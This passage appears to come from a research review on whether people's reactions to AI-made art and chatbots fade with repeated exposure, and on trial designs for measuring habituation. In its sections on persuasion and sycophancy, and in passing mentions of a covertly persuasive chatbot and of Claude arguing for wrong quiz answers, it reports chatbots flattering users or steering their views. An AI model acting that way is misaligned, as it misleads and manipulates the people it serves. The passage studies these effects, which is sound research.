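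The evidence is less consistent for music. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) had 178 people each listen to 18 tracks from a set of 76 made with the AI tools Suno and Stable Audio. They told one group that AI had composed the music, told another that it came from film soundtracks, and asked a third to guess whether each track was by a human or AI. Average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 were 3.18 in the soundtrack group, 2.88 in the AI group and 2.87 in the guessing group.

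The label "film soundtrack" suggests a professional composer and a dramatic scene, which may have raised ratings and accounted for part of the 0.30-point gap. Comparison with the guessing group doesn't resolve this, because those listeners knew that some of the music could be AI-made.

When Stammer and colleagues controlled for listeners' attitudes to AI, personality and musical tastes, the gap shrank to 0.21 points and was no longer significant (95% interval −0.02 to 0.43). That interval includes both zero and the original gap, so it is too wide to support their conclusion that attitudes largely drove the effect. They also measured attitudes after the music, so listeners who disliked an hour of "AI music" could have given more negative answers because of it. Controlling for those answers would then remove part of the label's effect.

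The tool used to make the music affected scores more than the label did. Suno's tracks scored 0.59 points higher than Stable Audio's. A listener who tried AI music once, with Stable Audio, could easily mistake a dislike of its output for a dislike of AI.

The effect of an AI label may also depend on the genre of music. Stammer and colleagues found no differences between genres, but they cite experiments by Shank and colleagues in which the label lowered liking for classical music and not for electronic music, perhaps because listeners expect electronic music to come from machines. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* reports a study by Wu and Holmes in which the label made people engage less deeply with music even when a human had made it.

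### The comparison with photography

One explanation for the penalty is that people aren't yet used to AI art. De Rooij compares the reaction with nineteenth-century anxiety over photography, and told Dolan that the resistance may be "transitional rather than permanent". The poet Charles Baudelaire called photography art's mortal enemy in 1859, but the Museum of Modern Art in New York opened a photography department in 1940.

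The comparison is encouraging for AI art, but it doesn't show that individuals got used to photographs, because 81 years is long enough for a new generation to have replaced the critics of 1859. People also learned to see the photographer's skill in the choice of subject, the framing and the moment. Photography may have won acceptance for that reason, or because audiences stopped finding cameras strange. If it was because people recognized the skill, AI pictures that an artist has shaped over weeks could follow photography into museums, while pictures made by typing one sentence would not.

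Unfamiliarity also doesn't easily explain why the penalty depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues asked 102 students to rate ideas for using new materials, such as preserving flowers in resin. The ideas scored about the same for novelty and usefulness whether they were labeled as coming from AI or from a person. The study was small, and its evidence for no difference was only weak to moderate. But if the AI label put people off simply because AI is new, it should have lowered these ratings too. Unfamiliarity could still explain the result if students are used to asking AI for ideas but not for paintings.

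### What forgery suggests about the penalty

The other explanation is that people value human effort, intention and authenticity for their own sake. Forgery is the best case for it, because people have known about forgeries for centuries and have not become indifferent to them. In 1937 the art historian Abraham Bredius announced the discovery of a masterpiece by Vermeer, *The Supper at Emmaus*, and a museum in Rotterdam acquired it. In 1945 the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren confessed that he had painted it himself. The canvas was the same, but its standing collapsed and has never recovered.

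Philosophers disagree about whether this reaction makes sense. Alfred Lessing argued in *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965) that a forgery can be as beautiful as a genuine work but lacks originality, which is the achievement of a particular artist at a particular time. On this view, someone who admired the false Vermeer's colours had no reason to stop admiring them. Denis Dutton replied in *Artistic Crimes* (1979) that we can't appreciate a work's beauty separately from the artist's achievement, because every work of art is a kind of performance. A listener who is thrilled by a pianist's speed, and then learns that an engineer sped up the recording, was wrong about what the pianist achieved, even though the recording sounds the same.

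On Dutton's view, an AI label corrects a belief about what someone accomplished, so it is reasonable to rate the work lower, and people have no reason to stop doing so as they get used to AI. Lessing's view would justify a lower rating for originality or skill but not for beauty. The experiments fit a mixture of the two views, since the label lowers ratings of meaning and skill the most but also lowers ratings of beauty and liking.

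Reactions to forgeries may not predict reactions to honest AI labels, because a forger lies and an honest label deceives nobody. People may hate the lie rather than the copy. George Newman and Paul Bloom's *Art and Authenticity* (2012) helps address this objection, because its five experiments asked people to value duplicates of originals in imagined situations. People valued original art above perfect duplicates. Newman and Bloom attribute this partly to the original being a unique creative act and partly to its physical contact with the artist. The creative act can still matter for a poem on a screen, but physical contact can't matter much, because no poet has touched it.

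Evidence on effort points the same way, with some complications. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 60 students rated paintings attributed to human artists, an ordinary AI or "SuperPainter", an invented AI said to spend 30 to 40 minutes on each picture. They rated SuperPainter's paintings as more creative, beautiful and refined than the ordinary AI's, but didn't like them significantly more. They rated the human artists' paintings highest. However, the description also said SuperPainter had taken four years and 500 million yuan to develop, so students may have expected better pictures regardless of the effort spent on each one.

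*Humans versus AI* cites an experiment by Chamberlain and colleagues in which viewers were less biased against robot-made art when they saw videos of the robots making it. Viewers may have been rewarding visible effort. They may also have enjoyed the novelty of watching a robot paint, which would have offset the bias without removing it.

Raj and colleagues favour authenticity as the explanation for the lower ratings. Whenever they measured how authentic a text seemed, the AI label reduced it, and the rating penalty disappeared once they adjusted for perceived authenticity. But in one experiment the label also reduced perceived humanness, emotional response, meaningfulness and effort, and adjusting for any one of these removed the penalty too. All five measures may therefore reflect a single overall impression, since a reader who likes a story less will probably also call it less authentic.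 The researchers answer that authenticity still predicted ratings after they adjusted for the other measures. This supports their explanation, but only an experiment that changes how authentic a text seems could show that authenticity is the cause.

The identical penalties for AI alone and for a writer using AI are the hardest result to reconcile with this explanation. If readers valued human effort and intention, a story with a human author should have received a smaller penalty. Perhaps readers assumed that the AI had done all the work. Researchers could test this with a label that described what the writer did.

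Some objections fit neither explanation. In comments to Stammer and colleagues, listeners complained that companies had trained AI on musicians' work without consent and that AI would put musicians out of work. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, students who read that a company might replace its illustrators with AI chose the AI-labelled picture less often than students who read that the AI would lighten the illustrators' workload. This part of the penalty could shrink if companies paid artists for training data, or grow if more illustrators lost their jobs, regardless of how familiar people became with AI pictures.

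### What each explanation predicts for repeated exposure

Hardly any of this research could show whether the penalty for an AI label fades with familiarity. *Dual-pathway processing of AI-generated Chinese ink painting* notes that showing each picture once can't reveal whether AI authorship comes to seem normal, and calls for studies with repeated exposure. In *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025) compared people who had just seen supposedly AI-made art with people who had seen no art. Seeing the art made no significant difference to whether the 470 participants accepted AI as an artist or felt threatened by it, but one sitting is too little to test the effect of familiarity.

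A longer study could separate the explanations by also varying what people learn about the human contribution. In this invented example, the numbers are the points that a person's first and fiftieth AI pictures lose because of the caption.

| Caption | If only unfamiliarity matters | If only human effort and intention matter |
|---|---|---|
| "AI made this from one sentence" | 0.4, then 0 | 0.4, then 0.4 |
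| "An artist spent three weeks directing AI" | 0.4, then 0 | 0.1, then 0.1 |

Real results would probably fall in between, with a penalty that shrinks for a while and then levels off. The penalty that remains would be part of AI's substantive influence. Researchers would need to randomise how many AI pictures people see beforehand, and show the comparison group the same number of human-made ones so that both groups are equally tired of looking at art. The final pictures should be new to everyone, because, as *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* notes, repeating a picture can itself raise or lower how much people like it, depending on the task.

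The penalty could also grow. Nelson Goodman argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) that knowing a picture is a forgery gives the viewer a reason to look for differences, and that people learn to see them. Van Meegeren's forgeries deceived experts while experts counted them among Vermeer's works, but they became much easier to tell from real Vermeers once people could compare them as a group. Someone who has seen fifty pictures labelled as AI may likewise notice patterns they missed in the first. That would be learning about the content, which a study could detect by checking whether ratings of unlabelled AI pictures also fell.

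If the penalty shrinks to nothing, researchers would still need to check why, because people may have stopped reading the caption. Todasco and Cesare recruited 300 people, and 43 of them couldn't correctly say who the label had named as the author, although they had seen it just before a story of about 200 words. Many more might miss the label by the fiftieth picture. A belief check at that point would show whether people had accepted AI art or had merely stopped noticing which pictures were AI-made. If they had stopped noticing, the penalty could return as soon as someone told them a picture was AI-made.

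## Measuring how reactions change with repeated exposure

To find out whether a reaction to AI wears off, researchers have to compare people's responses after different amounts of exposure. The quickest designs take an hour, but those that can isolate the effect of repeated exposure take weeks and need far more people.

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Order effects within one session | Whether the response changes over the first few exposures | Whether it changes over weeks |
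| Novices against experienced users | How the response differs between people with different habits | Whether experience caused the difference |
| Run-in period | The effect on people who already know the system | How large the novelty effect was |
| Repeated sessions with a single-exposure group | How regular users differ from first-time users on the same date | What remains after people stop |
| Staggered starts and stops | The global, immediate, habituation and carry-over effects | Small effects, unless the sample is very large |

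### Order effects within one session

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, such as how much money to share with a stranger, drawn at random from a set of 30 and presented in random order. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For most of the decisions, they then talked with a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding. The chatbot mostly raised arguments for what they were already inclined to do, but a chat with the standard version still narrowed the gap between people leaning in opposite directions by 0.22 SD, compared with decisions made without a chat.

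This effect did not change significantly over the session. It was 0.179 SD in the first five tasks and 0.236 SD in the last five (p = 0.36), and it did not differ significantly across the ten task positions either (p = 0.91). The paper's main text misprints the first figure as 1.79, but its appendix gives 0.179.

The result rules out a rapid fade in the effect but not a moderate one. The 95% confidence interval for the change, calculated from the p-value, runs from a weakening of about 0.06 SD, roughly a third of the effect in the first five tasks, to a strengthening of about 0.18 SD, which would double it. The participants were unlikely to show much of a novelty effect anyway. About two-thirds used AI tools at least weekly, so chatbots had probably stopped feeling new to them long before the study. They also had little chance to get used to any one thing, because every task was different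 and the chatbot switched at random between two models and two sets of instructions.

In the quiz experiment discussed earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over humans in steering people's answers shrank by about two-thirds over the ten questions, according to an early version of *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025).

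The two results are compatible, because the chatbots gave people different reasons to trust them. Claude argued for the wrong answer on about half of the questions, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's standard chatbot made people slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. The quiz takers may also have gradually realised that they were talking to an AI. The researchers had told them that their partner could be a human or an AI, and by the end 91% of those paired with Claude thought it was an AI. The researchers didn't ask them earlier, so the data don't show when they worked it out.

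Conlon and Schwardmann mixed decisions without a chat into the sequence. This is good practice, because fatigue alone may change how people decide late in a session. But someone whose tenth decision is made without a chat has already had six or seven chats. If they learned from those chats to consider the other side, their unaided decisions will have changed too, and the last chat will seem to have less effect than it would on someone who had never had one.

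*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* examines this problem for trials that randomise whether a person gets algorithmic help with each decision. In its simplest model of growing over-reliance, a person's accumulated exposure levels off at the share of decisions made with help. If people get help with half their decisions, the trial will capture only about half of the change that constant use would eventually cause.

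### Novices, experienced users and run-in periods

Comparing novices with experienced users in a single session seems to show the effect of months of exposure. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the standard chatbot narrowed the gap more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less often (p = 0.02). They suggest that experienced users know chatbots are agreeable and take this into account.

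However, the two groups may have differed from the start, as in the earlier comparisons of readers who knew AI well with readers who didn't. The frequent users also found the conversations 0.43 SD more useful, perhaps because they are good at getting useful information from AI. To isolate the effect of experience, researchers would have to give a random half of a group of novices access to a chatbot and test everyone later.

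A run-in period is a stretch of ordinary use before random assignment, meant to let first reactions settle. The eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot included one. A run-in is especially useful for a tool that people use badly at first. Wang and Baiocchi recommend that people get past this stage in realistic training sessions before they use such a tool for real decisions.

A run-in also changes the control group from people who never used the AI to people who used it and then stopped. In the earlier invented example of a chatbot that argued for a policy once a week, suppose that everyone had used it for seven weeks and the researchers had then told a random half to stop. Average support would have been 54 among the regular users and 53 among those who had stopped, so the researchers would have concluded that the chatbot adds 1 point of support, although using it throughout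 adds 4.

Researchers can let participants get used to a chatbot without shifting their opinions by starting with a run-in period in which it answers questions but doesn't argue for anything. A random half of the participants can then switch to a persuasive version. This removes the novelty of the chatbot, but its arguments and the experience of being argued with will still be new.

People who dislike the system may also quit during the run-in and never enter the trial. Its results will then apply only to people who liked the system enough to stay, so researchers should report how many left.

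### A comparison group with a single exposure

Following the same people over many sessions shows how their responses change, as in the month-long experiment where the appeal of a relationship-seeking chatbot slowly declined. But if ratings fall between January and March, the cause could be repeated use, a scandal involving the company, or warmer weather.

A study can separate habituation from outside events by adding a group that uses the system only once, in the same week as the regular users' last session. Events such as a scandal or a change in the weather then affect both groups, so the difference between them is the habituation effect.

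Researchers can also give one group a single session in the first week and question them again at the end of the study. They can then measure how much of one conversation's effect remains, and compare this group with people who had a dozen more conversations to see whether the extra ones added anything.

People waiting for their only session should do something comparable in the meantime, such as talking to a plain assistant or completing the same questionnaires about another topic. Otherwise the regular users will have had more practice with the study as well as with the chatbot.

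### The stepped double wedge

In an ordinary stepped wedge trial, groups start a treatment one after another, so the treated periods form a wedge on the timetable. Wang and Baiocchi's stepped double wedge design adds a second wedge, made up of groups that start together and stop one after another.

The researchers first divide the study into periods. They then randomly assign people to twice as many groups as there are periods. A four-week trial of a chatbot would have eight groups:

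| Group | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI | AI | 119 |
| Stops in week 4 | AI | AI | AI | – | 84 |
| Stops in week 3 | AI | AI | – | – | 73 |
| Stops in week 2 | AI | – | – | – | 68 |
| Starts in week 2 | – | AI | AI | AI | 96 |
| Starts in week 3 | – | – | AI | AI | 102 |
| Starts in week 4 | – | – | – | AI | 116 |
| Never | – | – | – | – | 142 |

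Researchers measure everyone each week and compare groups within that week. In week 3, the people due to stop in week 4 have so far had the same experience as the "always" group, so researchers can combine the two. For the same reason, they can combine the people due to start in week 4 with the "never" group. This gives four comparisons:

| Effect in week 3 | Average of | Minus average of |
|---|---|---|
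| Global | Always + stops in week 4 | Never + starts in week 4 |
| Immediate | Starts in week 3 | Never + starts in week 4 |
| Habituation | Always + stops in week 4 | Starts in week 3 |
| Carry-over | Stops in week 3 | Never + starts in week 4 |

The groups that started or stopped in week 2 don't count towards any of these estimates, because they provided theirs a week earlier.

Combining the groups is valid only if people don't change their behaviour in anticipation of gaining or losing access. Someone who knows that their companion chatbot will disappear next week may already be withdrawing from it, so researchers should avoid announcing individual dates when it is ethical to withhold them. Combining the groups also requires that participants don't influence one another. If regular users repeat the chatbot's arguments to friends in the "never" group, researchers can no longer use that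 group to see what happens without the chatbot.

The group sizes in the timetable come from applying Wang and Baiocchi's formula to 800 people. The formula minimizes the worst-case total error of the four estimates (a "minimax" allocation). The "never" group is the largest because three of the four effects depend on it. The groups that stop can be smaller because each is compared as a recently stopped group only once, and only to estimate the carry-over effect.

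The main drawback of the double wedge is lower precision. In week 4, only the 261 of 800 people in the "always" and "never" groups count towards the estimate of the global effect. An ordinary trial with two groups of 400 would estimate it with a margin of error a little over half as large. With one rating per person that week, the habituation and carry-over effects would each have to be nearly 0.4 SD for the trial to have 80% power to detect them. Wang and Baiocchi therefore suggest the ordinary trial when participants are few, and the double wedge when the sample is large and a pilot study or experience gives reason to expect that behaviour will change.

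### How Google measured what users learn

Internet companies developed similar methods earlier. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google measured whether people learn to ignore the ads beside their search results. If Google showed more ads, clicks changed immediately because there was more to click on. The effect of any learning was much smaller, and seasonal changes or updates elsewhere in the system could easily hide it. The researchers found it practically impossible to correct for such changes statistically.

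In one ad experiment, researchers added a post-period to isolate the effect of earlier exposure. One group saw changed ads for several months while the other saw the usual ads, and then both saw identical ads. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what the groups had experienced before. When both groups return to the usual version, the difference measures the carry-over effect.

A post-period can measure habituation only after the treatment has ended, so Google added a second group that saw the changed ads for only one day. Each day, it drew this group at random from a large pool of users who otherwise saw the usual ads, so nearly everyone in it was new to the change. Google could then measure habituation while the experiment was still running by comparing that day's group with users who had been seeing the changed ads for a long time.

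Google tracked ten changes in this way. People's willingness to click depended on the quality of the ads they had been seeing, and it moved towards a new level quickly at first and then more slowly. On phones, the long-term effects were strong enough that Google cut the number of ads by about half over two years, although short tests might have supported showing more ads.

A company with millions of chatbot users could do the same with a new persona, giving it to some users for months and to a new random sample each day. University researchers rarely have access to that many users. People in each day's sample might notice that their chatbot's personality had changed overnight, and react to the change as well as to the persona.

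### An estimate from two groups

Sadeghi and colleagues wanted a method that Microsoft could apply to thousands of experiments without dividing users into many groups. They used difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change over time:

(T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

Here T is the treatment group's average, C is the control group's average, and the numbers mark the early and late periods. In an invented example, people with an AI language tutor practise for 30 minutes a day in week 1 and 24 in week 4, while people with the old app practise for 20 and then 21. The estimate is (24 − 30) − (21 − 20) = −7 minutes, so the tutor's advantage has fallen from 10 minutes to 3.

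With only two groups, each average is more precise, and comparing people with their own earlier behaviour removes much of the variation between them. Sadeghi and colleagues tested this in a simulated 14-day experiment with a novelty effect that faded at a rate of 0.333 a day. Their method estimated the rate at 0.339, with a standard error of 0.052. The version with staggered starts, which split the same users into 14 groups, estimated it at 0.581 with a standard error of 2.107, too imprecise to be useful.

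The extra precision comes from the strong assumption that nothing except users' experience changes the effect over time. If exams began in week 4, pupils might have stopped using the tutor because of the exams rather than familiarity, and the estimate would include that change. In Wang and Baiocchi's terms, difference-in-differences measures the whole change in the global effect. This equals the habituation effect only if newcomers in week 4 would respond as strongly as newcomers did in week 1, and researchers can't check this without late starters.

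One of Microsoft's own experiments shows that the label "user-learning" can be misleading. After an update, an app opened on a special page about the changes for the treatment group, but only at the first launch. The control group saw the regular page. Views of the regular page were 5.07% lower in the treatment group over the first three days, but by the third week the gap was 1.23% and no longer significant. The method gave a significant result for user-learning in the first week. But the special page replaced the regular one only once per person, so the gap would have shrunk even if nobody had learned anything.

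### Telling habituation from fatigue

Psychologists had to solve a similar problem with animals. A rat that works less and less to switch on a light may have grown used to the light or may be tired. *Habituation to pain* quotes the standard definition of habituation, which excludes declines in response caused by muscle or sensory fatigue.

The classic test is to change the stimulus and see whether the response recovers. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes an experiment in which rats could switch on a light at the front of a chamber. They did so less and less over half an hour. When their responses started to switch on a light at the back instead, they responded more than they had before the decline, so exhaustion could not have caused it.

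An older version of the test presents a different stimulus and then returns to the original, to see whether the response to the original has recovered. The two versions can give different results. In *Auditory habituation to simple tones*, adults' brain responses grew when the pitch of a repeated tone changed, but their response to the original tone did not significantly recover afterwards. According to the paper, the revised criteria for habituation emphasise the response to the changed stimulus.

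In a hypothetical study, people discuss local taxes every week with a chatbot that has a cheerful persona, and their ratings of the conversation fall from 80 to 60 by the tenth session. For the eleventh, the researchers randomly assign each person to continue as before or to get a new persona, a new topic or a new underlying model.

If a new persona raises ratings back to 80 while they stay at 60 in the unchanged group, fatigue can't explain the decline, because both groups have completed the same number of sessions. People had apparently lost interest in the old persona. If only a new topic restores the ratings, people had probably lost interest in taxes but were still happy with the chatbot.

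If experienced users' ratings recover when they switch to a new model, the cause may be better answers rather than novelty. To check, researchers need to compare newcomers who start with the new model with newcomers who start with the old one. If both groups give a first rating of 80, better answers probably don't explain the recovery. The same check is useful for a new persona, which may simply be more likeable.

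If none of the changes helps, fatigue is only one possible reason. People may be bored with the whole study, or so used to chatbots that another one makes no difference. The changes may also have been too small. In the mathematical model in *Habituation as optimal filtering*, the response recovers more when the new stimulus differs more from the old one, so a chatbot with a new name but the same turns of phrase may be too similar to provide a fair test. Giving people a week off doesn't distinguish fatigue from habituation, because people can recover from both in that time.

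A recovery may be brief, since a new persona is also a novelty. Researchers should follow people for several more sessions. If ratings fall from 80 to 60 again, newness probably caused much of the initial response to each persona. A company might then keep its users' response high by introducing a new persona every month. A study of a single persona would then underestimate the product's effect.

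### When people leave

Dropout can make a response seem to grow while it is shrinking. Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot after the first week. Sixty of them give it 80 out of 100 and forty give it 40, so the mean is 64. By week 8, the forty have left and the sixty have lowered their rating by 15 points to 65. The mean has risen from 64 to 65, even though everyone who stayed rates the chatbot lower.

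Comparing the same people at both dates shows the fall from 80 to 65, but only for those who stayed. We don't know how the other forty would have rated the chatbot in week 8. If they had still given it 40, the overall mean would have been 55. The mean could have been anywhere from 39, if they had all given it 0, to 79, if they had all given it 100. Researchers can report this range, but such ranges are often too wide to be useful.

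Preventing the loss of participants works better. Researchers can pay everyone to answer the final questions, including people who have stopped using the chatbot. For some outcomes, though not for ratings, researchers can also fill in an obvious value for a missing person. Sadeghi and colleagues count users who don't come back as having made zero clicks, and the same would work for minutes spent with a chatbot.

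Random assignment doesn't protect a study from this problem. If an irritating chatbot drives away a third of its users and the control group loses hardly anyone, the people who remain in the two groups are no longer alike. Researchers can first check whether the groups have kept their original relative sizes, although groups that lose equal shares of their members can still differ in who left.

Plotting responses by number of sessions instead of by date introduces the same bias but makes it harder to notice. In the msn.com test described earlier, the users who had seen the changed button on five different days were probably the site's most loyal visitors. If loyal visitors respond differently from the start, the graph will slope even if nobody's response changes.

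### When the measurements change

People may also learn to use the rating scale differently. Someone who gives their first chatbot conversation 9 out of 10 may have nothing to compare it with. After twenty conversations, they know what a good one is like, and give 7 to one they enjoy as much as the first.

Researchers can detect whether participants have started using the rating scale more strictly by asking them to rate recordings of other people's conversations at several points in the study. For example, if participants' ratings of their own conversations fall from 80 to 70 while their ratings of comparable recordings fall from 60 to 54, up to 6 of the 10 points may reflect stricter use of the scale. Researchers should use different recordings each time, in random order, so that participants don't get tired of them.

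Choices with consequences are less vulnerable than ratings, because preferring one chatbot to another doesn't require a stable idea of what "7 out of 10" means. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a future conversation, and honoured the choice for a random 1% of them.

Researchers increasingly use language models to score conversations, and the scoring models can change too. Conlon and Schwardmann used Claude Sonnet 4 to count the arguments for and against each user's leaning. They also applied this method to 102 other models and found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024. But Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable during the project, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the models added after April 2026. If the newer scorer counted supporting arguments more strictly, it could have hidden a recent rise in sycophancy. Researchers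 could measure how far two scorers differ by having both score the same sample of answers before the older one becomes unavailable.

### When the chatbot is updated

A model update in the middle of a study can look like a change in the users. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated conversations with GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful, on a five-point scale, than conversations with the older GPT-4o. If a company had switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 halfway through a long study, ratings could have risen by a similar amount even if users' attitudes toward chatbots had stayed the same.

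Researchers who have access to a fixed version can avoid this. Schoenegger and colleagues, for example, specified a dated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In studies of commercial apps, where the company decides when to update, researchers should at least record the version and date of every conversation. A sudden change in reactions among both new and regular users on the day of an update suggests that the update caused it.

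Staggered groups help because regular users and newcomers get the new version on the same day. The two groups still aren't fully comparable, since regular users may miss the old version, which newcomers never used. The habituation effect measured after an update therefore includes any reaction to losing the old version.

### When everyone is getting used to AI

Participants can also become familiar with AI outside the study. In a hypothetical trial that begins in January, a group that starts in June serves as the newcomers. By then, many of them have used other chatbots at work. If their first reactions resemble those of people who have been in the trial since January, the measured habituation effect will be close to zero. Because both groups have become familiar with AI, this result wouldn't show that familiarity doesn't matter.

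Comparing the first reactions of people who start at different dates can reveal such a change, but bad publicity or a worse version of the chatbot could also lower first reactions. Researchers could better distinguish between these explanations by regularly asking all groups about their use of other AI systems, especially if first reactions fell mainly among people who had started using AI elsewhere.

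## Companion chatbots over weeks of use

A companion chatbot offers friendship, romance or emotional support rather than help with a task. People may talk to one every day for months, so several trials have followed users for weeks.

### A month with a warm or a cool chatbot

The most detailed study is the experiment mentioned earlier, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues describe in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In spring 2025 they recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A third of them had already used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, so chatbots weren't new to everyone.

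The researchers made five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B using a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that can be added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity as it produces text. Adding the vector made the chatbot warm, with jokes, simulated emotion and signs of interest in the user, while subtracting it made the chatbot formal and distant. Two versions were warm, two were cool and one was unsteered. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot had a memory of earlier conversations.

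In a second study, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the studies, so comparisons between the two are weaker than comparisons within each.

After every conversation, people rated how engaging the chatbot was on a scale from 0 to 100. The warm versions' lead shrank from 11 points at the start to 4 by the twentieth session.

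The daily changes reported earlier explain how the warm versions' lead shrank from 11 points to about 4.2. Over the 19 sessions after the first, the warm versions lost 0.17 points a session, or 3.2 in total, and the cool versions gained 0.19 a session, or 3.6 in total. Slightly more than half of the narrowing (0.19 / 0.36, or 53%) came from people coming to like the cool versions more. If researchers had attributed all of it to the fading novelty of a warm chatbot, they would have estimated the warm versions' decline at more than twice its true size.

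The unsteered version would be a more natural benchmark than a deliberately distant one. But the statistical model fits the daily change in ratings as a linear function of warmth, so it gives no independent estimate for the unsteered version.

### Three curves through twenty sessions

The earlier estimate that the warm versions' lead would disappear after about thirty conversations (near session 32) was based on the lead shrinking in a straight line, and other curves give different estimates.

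On an exponential curve, the lead shrinks by the same percentage each session and never quite reaches zero. The researchers report a 62% reduction over the 19 sessions, so the lead halves about every 14 sessions.

A third curve allows for a lasting preference. In the last column of this table, 3 of the 11 points are permanent (an invented figure) and the other 8 halve about every 7 sessions.

| Session | Straight line | Exponential curve | Curve with a floor |
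|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 40 | −3.0 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 60 | −10.2 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

All three curves start and end the trial at the same values. In between, they differ by at most about 1.6 points, which is less than the margin of error of about 2 points for the average lead over the whole month. Kirk and colleagues fitted only straight lines over time, so the 11 and the 4 are the two ends of a fitted line and can't show whether the trend was curved.

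The estimated size of the novelty effect depends heavily on the choice of curve. With the curve that has a floor, 8 of the 11 points were temporary, and with the exponential curve, nearly all of them were. The straight line is implausible over many sessions, since it implies that by session 60 people would find the cool versions 10 points more engaging. A twelve-week trial could distinguish the three curves, because they would be several points apart by then.

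### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the motivation to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but not always. A smoker may crave cigarettes long after they stop being enjoyable.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking with the daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, meaning how sad people felt each Friday that the week's conversations were over. Separation distress was 6 points higher with the warm versions than the cool ones. Over the month it rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, slightly faster with the warmer ones.

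Other effects of the warm versions also lasted or appeared only after repeated use. After a month, people who had talked with a warm version rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than people who had talked with a cool one. In the single-session study, the difference a month later was 1.3 points and could have been due to chance. Belief that AI systems are actually conscious differed by 4.9 points after a month of conversations, compared with 0.9 points after a single conversation. People also placed the warm versions 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. That difference had appeared by the end of the first week and did not change significantly afterwards.

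The effect of a warm personality on engagement ratings shrank by more than half. A company that tracked only those ratings would have missed that the personality was also changing what people believed about AI and whether they expected to seek its companionship again. If those changes last, they are substantive influence, even if people find the conversations less engaging over time.

The evidence that wanting grew is weaker than the evidence that liking faded. Most of the rise in separation distress came in week 4, the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. In earlier weeks they could expect another conversation on Monday, so the question about sadness meant something different then.

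At the end, the researchers also let people choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and leaving at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, and 44% did it. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as after a single session, though people may just feel that they should be more polite after a month of contact. Averaged over the versions, warm chatbots did not receive significantly more goodbyes than cool ones.

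Wanting rose while liking fell in 23.0% of participants, which Kirk and colleagues interpret as a signal of dependency forming. But wanting rose in 68.2% of all participants and liking fell in 41.1%, so about 28% (0.682 × 0.411) would show both changes if the two were unrelated. The actual share was lower because liking and wanting tended to move in the same direction. The classification also counts any rise or fall, however small.

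The randomised comparison is more informative. For every 23 people who talked with a warm version instead of a cool one, about one more showed this pattern. For every 11 people who discussed personal matters with a warm version instead of policy with a cool one, about one more did. The researchers used one-sided tests for these comparisons, which make significance easier to reach.

### Growing closer in the first week

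Two other studies found that people became more attached to AI with repeated use. In Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues' (2025) *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, 89 people talked to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Pi about their lives and feelings for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks. Another 60 used the internet and AI as usual. In the first group, attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points and perceived AI empathy rose by 26.

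Those numbers look far larger than the ones from the British trial, partly because they are percentage changes from the starting score. On the study's five-point scale, moving from 2 to 3 counts as a rise of 50%. The researchers also suggested that participants try to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the AI, so some may have reported attachment because they thought they were supposed to. About a quarter of participants dropped out.

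In Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues' (2026) *Tailored to you*, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, and another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire. A control group's chatbot started afresh each day.

People felt closer to the chatbot with every session, and found it more competent and more useful. These ratings rose about equally fast in all three groups. The control group's chatbot couldn't get to know anyone, so its users' growing closeness must have come from changes in the people themselves or from the daily topics, which also changed. In the British trial, people clearly noticed the chatbot's memory, but it likewise had no detectable effect on how engaging they found the chatbot.

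People may grow closer to a chatbot during the first week and lose some of that feeling afterwards. This would explain why Akbulut and colleagues found growing closeness over five days, while in the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. Kirk and colleagues asked about understanding only on Fridays, so their first measurement came after five conversations, when Akbulut and colleagues had already stopped. The studies also used different models and topics, so only a trial with daily measurements over a month could confirm this pattern.

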